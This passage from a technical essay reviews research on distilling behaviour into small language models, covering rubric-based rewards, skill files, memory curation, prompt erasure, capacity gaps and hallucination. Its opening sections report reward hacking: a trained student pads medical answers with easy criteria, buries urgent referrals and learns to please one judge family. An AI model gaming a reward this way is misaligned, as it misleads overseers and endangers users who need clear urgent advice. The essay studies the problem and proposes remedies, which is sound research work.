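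After training, the student's responses were about four times as long. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. In another case, it first advised calling an ambulance after more than 2,000 characters. Two judge models also compared pairs of responses without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model's response in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other did in nearly all of them.

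The paper attributes this to adding up the points. A correct decision about urgency may earn as many points as a reminder to drink fluids, but the reminder is easy, while the decision requires clinical reasoning that the student often gets wrong. A response that misses the decision can make up the points with unrequested advice. In the worked example above, easy behaviours likewise compensate for a missing right answer.

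The researchers tested this explanation before training by editing the untrained model's responses and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording the response changed it, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it. A developer could check a behaviour reward the same way, by inserting an empty verification phrase into trajectories and seeing whether the judge's score rises.

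The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if the response meets all of its criteria:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where $G_k$ is a group and $W_k$ is the total weight of its criteria. (Criteria that describe something to avoid count as met when the response avoids it.) If the criteria are independent, the value of meeting one more is proportional to the chance that the response meets the rest of its group. Suppose a reminder to drink fluids shares a group only with the decision about urgency. If the student gets that decision right 20% of the time, the reminder pays only in that 20% of responses. The more reliable the decision becomes, the more the reminder is worth.

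Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. In the test with edited responses, naming an item added only 2.2 points to the ProRubric score, and the needless test now lowered it by 5.8. For the message about the baby's fever, the student trained with ProRubric wrote 5,300 characters and met both physician criteria.

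The table shows how the medical student scored with different rewards, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Summed criteria, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
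| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the responses by 42% hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Changing how the same criteria combine into a reward, such as by grouping them, recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score is simpler than grouping and worked equally well on medical questions. In science, however, both methods recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness with the original criteria, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5.

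Yang and colleagues describe a similar finding for rewards on individual reasoning steps. Cheng and colleagues identified summing the step rewards as a main cause of reward hacking, and reduced it considerably by using the lowest reward among the remaining steps instead. A bad step then limits the overall reward, however many good-looking steps surround it.

ProRubric reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Its student still scores 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, and its responses are about three times as long. The group scores are added together, so a response can still make up for failing one group by satisfying another. Summing criteria also affected domains differently, lowering appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raising it by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the researchers can't yet explain.

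The judge is another weakness. After the student was trained on summed criteria, its responses passed with a judge from the training judge's family but failed with a judge from another family on nearly half of the physician criteria, up from about a quarter before training. The student had partly learned to satisfy one family of judges. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the student, so the criteria can change as the student does, but training still depends on a judge.

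In one comparison in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers used no reward and instead fine-tuned the same model on example responses released with the medical rubrics. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model and every student trained on a rubric, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. However, its score on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric left it at 65.1. For the quality that the physicians' criteria measure, showing the student good responses still worked much better than rewarding it for meeting a list of criteria.

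## Writing the behaviour into the small model's prompt

A developer can also describe the teacher's behaviour in the student's prompt, without changing the student's parameters. The description might be one line about checking each claim in a second source, a list of strategies, or a skill file. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a common format for skills, which is a folder containing a required instruction file, SKILL.md, and optional scripts, templates and reference documents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections by the spring of 2026, some of them duplicates.

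### From trajectories to a skill file

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete method for turning trajectories into finished text. In its main experiments, an agent edits spreadsheets by writing and running Python code. The inputs are 200 spreadsheet problems with known answers and a starting skill. The starting skill is either Anthropic's published spreadsheet skill or a draft that a model wrote from general knowledge.

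1. Collect. The agent attempts each problem with the starting skill in its prompt, and a program marks the result right or wrong.
2. Analyse. The same model, under a different prompt, reads each trajectory and proposes an edit to the skill (a patch). For a success, it reads the trajectory once and lists the patterns that contributed. For a failure, it can open the files and compare them with the right answer, and it has to test its explanation by making a minimal fix and marking the result again. It discards failures it can't explain.
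3. Merge. The model combines up to 32 patches at a time, then combines the results, until one patch remains. Its prompt asks it to remove duplicates, settle contradictions and favour edits that many patches propose independently, since a lesson that recurs probably reflects the task and not one odd spreadsheet. A program applies the final patch to the skill.

In one failed attempt, the agent deleted rows outside the range the task specified. The resulting patch added instructions to stay within the range, leave blank rows that serve as padding, and count the rows afterwards. Another 52 patches dealt with similar damage, and the merged version included a rule to delete rows from the bottom up so that the remaining row numbers don't shift. Of the 323 patches in that run, 55% concerned recalculating formulas, because the agent's Python library writes a formula as text and the cell has no value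 until a separate script calculates it. Rare problems went into 13 reference files, which the agent opens only when it needs them.

Another frequent lesson, found in 43% of patches, was to reopen the finished file and confirm that every target cell holds the expected value. This is verification again, but the student's prompt now specifies when and how to check and what to compare.

Testing each explanation of a failure makes a large difference to the diagnosis. Ni and colleagues compared their analyst, which runs such tests, with one that only read the log and wrote its patch in a single call. On 33 failures that both analysed, the two strongly agreed about 4 and clearly disagreed about 18. When the log contained a parsing error, the log-only analyst identified it as the cause in 57% of cases, compared with 14% for the analyst that ran tests. The log-only analyst once reported three causes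 of failure for an output that was correct. Jin and colleagues' comparison prompt also relied on reading alone, so it may have produced similar errors. However, the test requires a known answer, and Ni and colleagues did not apply it to patches from successful attempts.

### Moving the file to a model of another size

Ni and colleagues used two models, Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, each to both write skills and use them. The smaller model has 35 billion parameters, well above the usual boundary for "small", but only about 3 billion are active for each token. The table shows the share of 200 new spreadsheet problems that each model solved, averaged over three runs. The revised skills draw on both successes and failures.

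| Skill in the prompt | 122B model | 35B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| Anthropic's skill | 48.3% | 9.7% |
| Anthropic's, revised from the 122B model's attempts | 69.8% | 30.8% |
| Anthropic's, revised from the 35B model's attempts | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Draft from general knowledge | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| Draft, revised from the 122B model's attempts | 40.2% | 35.7% |
| Draft, revised from the 35B model's attempts | 34.5% | 24.5% |

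Anthropic's skill raised the larger model's score by 20 points but halved the smaller model's. A developer who tested the skill only on the larger model would have missed this drop. Revising the skill based on either model's attempts turned the smaller model's loss into a gain.

It is less clear whether the teacher or the student should supply the attempts. When the skill was developed from the draft, the 35B model did better with the version based on the larger model's attempts. When it was developed from Anthropic's skill, there was no clear difference between the two versions, given that gains vary by several points between runs. But on questions about Wikipedia tables, which played no part in writing the skills, the 35B model scored 51.2% with the Anthropic-derived version based on its own attempts and only 15.7% with the one based on the larger model's. One possible reason is that a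 student's failures show which mistakes it makes, and a stronger model may never make them. With the skills developed from drafts, however, the version based on the larger model's attempts did better on these questions too, scoring 49.8% against 38.1%.

With a skill written by the 35B model, the 122B model scored 81.4% on the Wikipedia questions, 57.65 points higher than with the weak draft. That gain is the most striking figure in the paper, but Anthropic's skill had already taken the same model to 74.7%. On the spreadsheet problems, the new skill added only a point to the draft's score.

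Using a strong model to write a skill file doesn't guarantee a good one. Ni and colleagues gave the same trajectories to Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's own tool for writing skills. Its revisions of the spreadsheet skill averaged 23.3% across the two users, compared with 29.0% for the unrevised skill and 48.6% for Ni and colleagues' method using only failures.

### Small models with files, large models without

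SkillsBench tests whether models can use written procedures, called skills. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, and a program marks the results. Each task comes with skills that human contributors selected or wrote for a class of problems. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness with and without the skills. With the skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved by 4 to 26 percentage points.

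The benchmark includes several pairs of models from the same company in the same harness:

| Smaller or older model | Without | With | Larger or newer model | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5% | 44.7% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9% | 41.4% | GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% |
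| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 52.8% |

In the first two pairs, the weaker model with skills beats the stronger one without them, although DeepSeek's two models were already level. In the other two pairs, it does much worse. The stronger model gains more from the same files in all four pairs, so the files widen the gap between the models. A skill file can make a cheap model good enough to replace an expensive one that has no file, but the expensive model is still better when both have the file.

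Li and colleagues also had three of the strongest combinations write their own skills before attempting each task. They scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skill, while the human-selected files raised their scores by 18 to 25 points. Sometimes the model never opened the file it had written, sometimes writing it took effort away from the task, and sometimes what it wrote was confident but wrong. An important difference from Trace2Skill is that these models wrote their skills before they had attempted anything. Ni and colleagues' draft from general knowledge was similarly useless until they revised it based on real attempts.

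The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates what a developer should expect, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, and every task came with skills suited to it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, is designed to test the more common situation, where an agent must choose from the installed skills and often has memories of earlier work.

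Tasks with compact or standard-length skill files gained about 20 points, while tasks with comprehensive documentation gained 0.7. These are different tasks, so file length may not be the cause, but a small model presumably has more trouble than a large one finding the useful lines in a long document. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the skills lowered the average score, by up to 7.4 points. The recurring problem was a file that prescribed a single correct but heavy procedure, with no guidance on when to use a simpler one.

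### When the file removes a good habit

A skill can also stop a model from doing something it already did well. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 software tasks, once with a skill for the task and once without, and aligned each pair of trajectories to find where they diverged. In one task the agent passed all the tests without the skill and 80% of them with it. The skill's last step was to commit and document the work, which the agent treated as the end of the job. Without the skill, it had gone on to a round of validation that the tests depended on.

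With only one run per condition, a drop of this size could be due to chance, but the trajectories show a plausible mechanism. If the teacher checks its work at the end and the summary of what it did omits that step, a student that follows the summary literally will check less than it did before. None of Zhou and colleagues' five automatic detectors, which look for effects such as copied text and unrequested files, flagged the case.

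Over all 49 tasks, the success rate rose by only 0.3 points, and 45 tasks showed no change. On 37 of them the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without help, so there was little room to improve. Yet the detectors found 522 instances of the skill influencing the work. In the task with the largest gain, 18 points, the agent applied the skill's template for shell scripts almost word for word. The higher score there came from copying, which would fail on a problem that didn't fit the template.

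Zhou and colleagues conclude that a skill should describe what a correct result looks like and leave the procedure to the model. Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*. They extracted from GPT-5.4's trajectories either an ordered plan of work or a description of the domain's records, their possible states and the rules, with no order of steps. The plans scored 1.7 points higher on customer and staff support tasks, while the descriptions did slightly better on professional work such as legal memos. Ordered steps evidently suit routine jobs, so Zhou and colleagues' rule is too general.

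Kang and colleagues found only small gains. Their best skill raised the success rate on support tasks by 3.8 points, from a baseline of 48.9%. To test the case where a company has records of ordinary use but doesn't know which attempts succeeded, they hid the outcomes from the model that wrote the skills. This lowered the success rate on support tasks by 3.1 points, removing most of the gain.

### Telling useful lessons from useless ones

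*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that writes a growing list of lessons from its tasks is a poor judge of which ones to keep. The researchers studied systems in which an agent writes short lessons after each batch of tasks and reads the whole list in later prompts. Using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks in simulated apps, they grew three lists from the same tasks by the same procedure, changing only the order and the random sampling. The agent scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three lists, and 78.4 with no list.

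One of the harmful lessons was to always pass a concrete answer when marking a task as complete. Many of the tasks should be completed without an answer. With rules like this in the prompt, the agent gave an unwanted answer on 69% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The model that reviewed the lessons had tagged this one as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It saw successful attempts in which the agent followed the rule, but had no attempts without the rule to compare them with.

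Pham and colleagues' method, Randomized Block Curation, supplies the comparison through a randomised trial.

1. Sort the lessons into eight blocks by similarity of meaning.
2. For each practice attempt, toss a coin for every block to decide whether to include it in the prompt.
3. Estimate each block's effect as the difference in average success with and without it:

$$\hat{\theta}_j = \bar{y}_{\text{with } j} - \bar{y}_{\text{without } j}$$

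4. Keep the blocks with positive effects, best first, up to 40% of the original length.
5. Do this for three separately grown lists, then test the shortened lists, the full lists and an empty prompt on new practice attempts, and use whichever scores best.

Because blocks are included at random, the other blocks are equally likely to be present in attempts with and without a given block, so a developer can estimate all eight effects from one set of attempts. The full method also adjusts for the difficulty of each task. If the agent succeeds in 62% of 200 attempts with a block and 54% of 200 without it, the estimated effect is 8 points. When each attempt is scored as a success or a failure, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ attempts in total, which is 5 points here. A developer would need about 10,000 attempts to measure the effect of a single line that changes the success rate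 by one or two points, so the method tests blocks instead.

The averages below cover two memory systems, three models and three benchmarks.

| What the agent reads | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 54.1 |
| Whole list | 55.5 |
| Lessons chosen by the system's own tags or counts | 53.8 |
| One list, cut by measured effects | 61.6 |
| Best of three whole lists or nothing, by practice score | 66.4 |
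| Full method | 66.9 |

The full method beats choosing the best whole list by only half a point. Most of the benefit comes from growing several lists and testing them before use, which is simpler and needs no blocks. Measuring blocks helps more when the lists get long or all of them do harm. On a shopping benchmark, the smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, scored 43.8 with no list, 32.4 with a whole list and 49.6 with the full method. The method did worse where the practice tasks didn't resemble the real ones.

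### Training on answers without the instruction

If an instruction works, the developer can use it to generate training data and then remove it from that data. Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) called this prompt erasure in *Orca 2*. They argued that a small model may need a different strategy from its teacher. GPT-4 could answer some questions directly, while a student with 7 or 13 billion parameters might do better working step by step. They therefore wrote instructions that made GPT-4 use the strategy they wanted the student to learn.

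One task was to put five shuffled sentences about a traffic policeman named Bruce in order. GPT-4 got it wrong by default and when given either of two general instructions to reason or explain, but got it right when given a five-step instruction written for this kind of task.

| | Before removal | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Find the theme, look for causes and effects, choose the opening sentence, order the rest, give the order as digits | Be a cautious, helpful and harmless assistant who follows instructions carefully |
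| Task | The five sentences and a request for their order | The same |
| Text the student learns to write | An analysis of the theme, the causes and effects and the opening sentence, ending in 42351 | The same, word for word |

In the notation used earlier for fine-tuning, let $c$ be the detailed instruction and $x$ the task, with the general instruction included in $x$ for the student. The teacher writes $y$ given both $c$ and $x$, but the student's loss contains only $x$:

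$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x)$$

To lower this loss, the student has to make the analysis likely when nothing in the prompt asks for it, so it has to associate the strategy with the kind of task. This can work only if the student can tell from the task which instruction the teacher had. Mitra and colleagues sorted 1,448 tasks into 126 sub-categories so that the tasks in each could share an instruction. If similar tasks had come with different instructions, the student would have had no basis for choosing between the strategies.

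Orca 2 matched or beat models five to ten times its size on reasoning tests. Those models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the instruction.

In the Meta paper *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solve maths problems, review its solutions and write short named instructions, which they call behaviours. Some are ways of working, such as estimating whether an answer is reasonable, and others are facts or formulas. With relevant behaviours in the prompt, models used up to 46% fewer tokens at similar or better accuracy.

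They then had the 70-billion-parameter model solve a set of training problems twice, once normally and once with the entries it had written for each problem. Four students, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, learned from one set or the other, and none saw the entries in training or testing. Students trained on the solutions written with the entries scored higher on competition problems at nearly every limit on answer length. The two sets of solutions were right about equally often (42.7% and 44.4%), so correctness doesn't explain the difference. Conciseness might explain part of it, because the limits of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens were short for problems this hard, and a student that writes less is more likely to finish.

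The answers also still contain traces of the instruction after it is removed. When Didolkar and colleagues' model had the entries in its prompt, it often mentioned them by name in its solutions, for example by writing that it would now use the behaviour for turning words into equations. A student trained on such text can learn to cite a list it has never seen, whether or not it applies the technique. A developer should search the answers for references to the instruction before training on them.

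Reinforcement learning can also train a prompted behaviour into a model. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on about 30,000 maths problems. Each copy had its own instruction, which stayed the same throughout training. Half of the reward was for a right answer and half for following the instruction's format. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of maths, programming and science questions.

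| Instruction | Prompt only | After training with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.6 | not tested |
| Reason first | 39.3 | 47.0 |
| Plan first | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| Write code | 37.5 | 46.6 |
| Recall relevant knowledge | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Use examples (none supplied) | 26.1 | 47.6 |

Every instruction lowered the untrained model's average score, and every trained model scored higher than the untrained one. The instruction that gave the lowest score as a prompt led to the highest score after training, mainly because it had made the untrained model write unusable code on one benchmark, and training fixed this. Testing instructions on the untrained model is therefore a poor way to choose one for training. The trained models' scores differ only slightly, and there is no model trained without an instruction to compare them with, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed to the improvement.

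### Compared with demonstrations and rewards

Producing a skill file takes little compute. Once the attempts had been collected, Ni and colleagues' method turned about 70 lessons from failures into a revised skill in three minutes on eight GPUs, with no training run. However, the student has to process the file with every task. The median skill file in Li and colleagues' collection has about 1,200 tokens of instructions, so a million tasks would add at least 1.2 billion tokens of input. Skills can also make the model do more work on a task. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the typical task used 9% more tokens with a skill, but one task used 22 times as many for a gain of 14 points. Fine-tuning may therefore be cheaper overall for a student that does the same job very often.

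Files are also easy to undo. A developer can delete one line and leave everything else as it was, whereas removing one behaviour from a fine-tuned student usually means returning to an earlier version and retraining. Kang and colleagues give this as a reason for companies to prefer skills, along with the fact that people can inspect them. An overseer can read exactly what the developer asked the student to do, which is impossible with a set of parameters and laborious with 20,000 demonstrations. But the text shows only the request, not its effect on the student. The rule about always giving an answer would have passed most reviews, and only measurement revealed the harm. Prompt erasure gives up much of the advantage of using files, since the developer still has the instruction as a record but can no longer change the student by editing it.

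The main limit of prompting is that the student must be able to follow the instruction. Prompting relies on abilities the model already has, whereas training with demonstrations or rewards can make a behaviour more likely in a model that rarely shows it. Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the skills they needed, and that many failures happened later, when the agents tried to carry them out.

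When the behaviour is a fixed procedure, a developer can avoid some of this difficulty by turning it into code. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this with successful trajectories from household simulations and websites. In one trajectory the agent checks two drawers, a desk and a bed before taking a book, and in another it checks two shelves and two drawers before taking a mug. The method reduces both to a single loop: go to the next place, open it if it opens, look for the object, and repeat until it is found. The student calls this function with the object's name, so it only has to recognise when a search is needed. The researchers keep only functions that work on new tasks, and they report that smaller models benefit from functions derived from a stronger model's trajectories. The method works where actions have predictable results, so it does not cover most of what a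 search agent does when weighing one source against another.

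## When the small model cannot carry out what it is shown

Demonstrations, rewards and instructions can all fail because the student cannot do what the teacher did. The student may be unable to keep its reasoning coherent for pages, as the teacher can. It may lack the facts that made the teacher's confident statement true. Or it may make an early mistake that the teacher never makes, and so reach a situation that no demonstration covers.

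### Reasoning that is too long for the student

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. They compared training on long solutions from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, with training on short ones from Qwen2.5-32B. They also compared training on solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with training on those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on five maths benchmarks for seven of the fine-tuned models.

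| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

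All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did worse with long solutions, and all five larger ones did better with them. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. They make the same claim about large teachers, but the evidence for it is weaker, since both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large teacher. The small teacher was also the same model as the Qwen2.5-3B student, so with that teacher the student was learning from its own correct solutions.

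Size may not be the whole explanation. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size, so Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack knowledge of the subject. They also found that training on long solutions or a large teacher's solutions most changed the likelihood of stylistic words such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

One remedy is to mix the training data. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 43.4 when trained on short solutions alone. Mixing the two teachers' solutions in the same ratio gave 45.8.

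In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the Qwen experiments with the released code and data. They also compared the results with the students' scores before training, which the original had not done. In most configurations, training had made the student worse. The 2025 ranking therefore mostly compares how much training harmed the students, and a developer choosing between long and short solutions would often have done better to use neither. They also report that a remedy from earlier work, apparently the mixing, had looked effective largely because its training settings updated the parameters fewer times.

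Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers' average accuracy was more than 30 percentage points above the students', so that the students had something to learn. They also let each teacher contribute every problem it solved, whereas Li and colleagues had kept only problems that both teachers solved. Training consistently helped on 11 tasks in the comparison of teacher sizes and on 10 in the comparison of solution lengths. On eight of the 11 tasks for teacher size, but only two of the 10 for length, the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students and lost its advantage with larger students.

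The harm from long reasoning was the clearest effect in the 2025 experiments, but it was rare on tasks where training was worthwhile. The effect of teacher size was common but is less certain than eight out of 11 suggests. Each task had only about 100 test questions, most results come from a single run, and no such pattern remained when four representative tasks were repeated with three random seeds. Where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did at least as well, largely because it solved more problems and so supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many demonstrations.

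*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studied what very small students keep from long solutions. The teachers were blends of a reasoning model and a short-answer model in six proportions, and the three students had 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The students scored lower after training than before in 41 of 54 combinations, often even when the teacher gave only short answers.

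To find what the students had retained, Kim and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which changed each layer along 16 directions. Students of the teachers that still reasoned at length shared between five and eight of these directions. Removing the shared part cut words like "wait" by at least 90% and left short, complete solutions. Adding it at double strength to a student of the short-answer teacher produced such words, but the student then rarely finished a solution. No edit raised average accuracy above that of the untrained student. These students had learned to sound like a reasoning model without solving more problems. However, the short-answer teacher could also solve every training problem, which made it harder for long reasoning to show an advantage.

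The 2025 result therefore holds only for students of up to 3 billion parameters on maths they have already been trained to do, where training on a modest amount of long reasoning hurts them more than training on short solutions. It does not support a general rule that small students need short reasoning or weak teachers. The amount of training may also matter. DeepSeek trained its 1.5-billion-parameter student on 800,000 samples rather than 7,500, and students can copy the length of long reasoning well before they can use it.

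Before choosing a teacher, a developer should check that it performs much better than the student on the task and that the trained student outperforms the untrained one. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that a 30-point difference between teacher and student was a fairly good guide to whether training would help. On three tasks with differences of 20 to 30 points, training did not reliably help.

A developer can also test individual demonstrations on the student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes giving the student the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish it. A solution that the student can almost never complete, even from halfway, is probably a poor one to imitate. In *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), some students picked up a habit of checking that they couldn't manage. They reached a correct intermediate answer, began an unnecessary check and switched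 to a wrong answer. Given the same text up to that point, their teachers kept the right answer 89–95% of the time.

### Facts the student does not have

When Gemini wrote that the US Geological Survey should have the most reliable data on a question, it drew on knowledge of what that agency publishes. A student model without this knowledge can still learn to write such sentences, and may then name an authority for any question, whether or not that authority is the right one.

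John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the general argument in a talk at Berkeley on 19 April 2023. As The Decoder reported, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to read answers off the graph. If the training data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the answer is already in the graph, the model learns to read it off. If they include a question about the title of the Han Solo film and that film is missing from the graph, the model learns to give an answer it has no basis for. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would make things up more often for this reason.

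Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added the reverse case, where a student can learn to say "I don't know" about things it does know because the teacher didn't know them. One reader objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had found fewer invented facts after supervised fine-tuning than before, and asked for experimental evidence.

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested the prediction with two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both models answered a set of trivia questions. The researchers replaced each model's wrong answers with "I don't know", then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on each set of answers separately. Averaged over five lengths of training, the smaller model gave 125% more wrong answers and 11% more right ones when trained on the larger model's set than when trained on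 its own set.

The larger model's set contained fewer cases of "I don't know", so the student may simply have learned to answer more often. Across the five results combined, it attempted about 7,900 more questions and got half of them right. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, separated the two explanations. They trained Llama 2 7B on three versions of the same trivia data:

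- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the questions it hadn't known, it increasingly said so on unfamiliar test questions.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers placed at random, its tendency to say so didn't depend on whether it knew the answer.

So it matters which questions carry the label, as well as how many. In a multiple-choice version, the researchers made B or C the answer to every unfamiliar training question, and the model learned to guess B or C by default on unfamiliar test questions. This strongly supports Schulman's argument, and it means that a developer can choose the default.

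The model's default response to unfamiliar questions also depends on the reward in reinforcement learning. The model guessed when a right answer earned 2 points and either a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3 points. It abstained when the rule was changed so that an abstention scored 0. Under the second rule, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

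Training on unknown facts can also make a model get facts wrong that it used to get right, a different kind of damage that researchers also call hallucination. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, classed a fact as unknown if Google's PaLM 2-S never produced it in many attempts with ten different prompts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its test accuracy fell steadily as it learned them. After complete training on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered only 56% of the questions it had previously answered reliably, compared with 96% when the researchers stopped training at the best point.

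Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested whether a learned habit of guessing explains this forgetting. If so, any new facts should cause forgetting. They taught a model invented facts, some about entities with realistic names and others about random strings. The facts about realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, while those about random strings caused almost none, even with a million facts. New facts evidently interfere with similar ones the model has already stored. This counts against Schulman's account as an explanation of forgetting, but it doesn't affect the finding by Kang and colleagues that a student learns what to say when it lacks the answer.

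To avoid training a student to assert facts it hasn't learned, the developer can ask it each question several times before training. If the student never answers correctly, the developer can drop the demonstration or replace the teacher's assertion with an admission of ignorance. The teacher's own expressions of doubt are no substitute for this test, because they don't show which questions the student can answer. For a search agent, demonstrations in which the teacher looks up the fact are preferable, because the student can copy a search without having learned the answer.

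The developer can limit forgetting by stopping training early, as Gekhman and colleagues suggest, or by restricting which parameters change. Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Their model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts. It kept 93% accuracy on held-out facts, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning. This suits a developer who wants the small model to learn the teacher's way of working without its knowledge.

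A student's hedging is not a dependable warning of unreliable reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a model's medical reasoning before and after distillation. Hedging still helped identify the weaker steps within an answer, but it didn't track the change in reliability that distillation had caused.

### Positions the teacher never reaches

A student can have the capacity and the knowledge and still fail, because the demonstrations show what to do only in situations the teacher reached. If a student has a 1% chance at each step of doing something the teacher would not have done, its chance of still being on the demonstrated path after 50 steps is $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. With a 3% chance per step, it is 22%.

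The damage depends on what happens next. If the student has no idea how to continue once it has left the path, every later step may go wrong too. With a chance $\epsilon$ of leaving at each of $T$ steps, the expected number of bad steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

because leaving at step $t$ spoils that step and the $T-t$ steps after it. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, working on imitation learning for robots and games, proved a general result of this kind: an imitator's extra errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. In the example with a 1% chance, the student spends an average of about 11 of 50 steps off the path. Over 100 steps the figure is about 37, more than three times as many for a task twice as long.

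This is a worst case. If the student can recover from a mistake within a step or two, its errors grow only in proportion to the length of the task. Demonstrations of error recovery are therefore valuable for long tasks. Keeping only successful trajectories removes some of these demonstrations, and it made recovery rarer in the Gemini data. But even the demonstrations that remain show recovery from the teacher's mistakes, which may differ from the student's.

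The year after, Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. For each situation the learner reached, the expert records what it would have done there. The developer adds these labels to the training data, trains the learner again and repeats the process. The learner thus sees what to do after its own mistakes. If the expert can recover quickly from them, the learner's errors grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

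### Letting the teacher score the student's attempts

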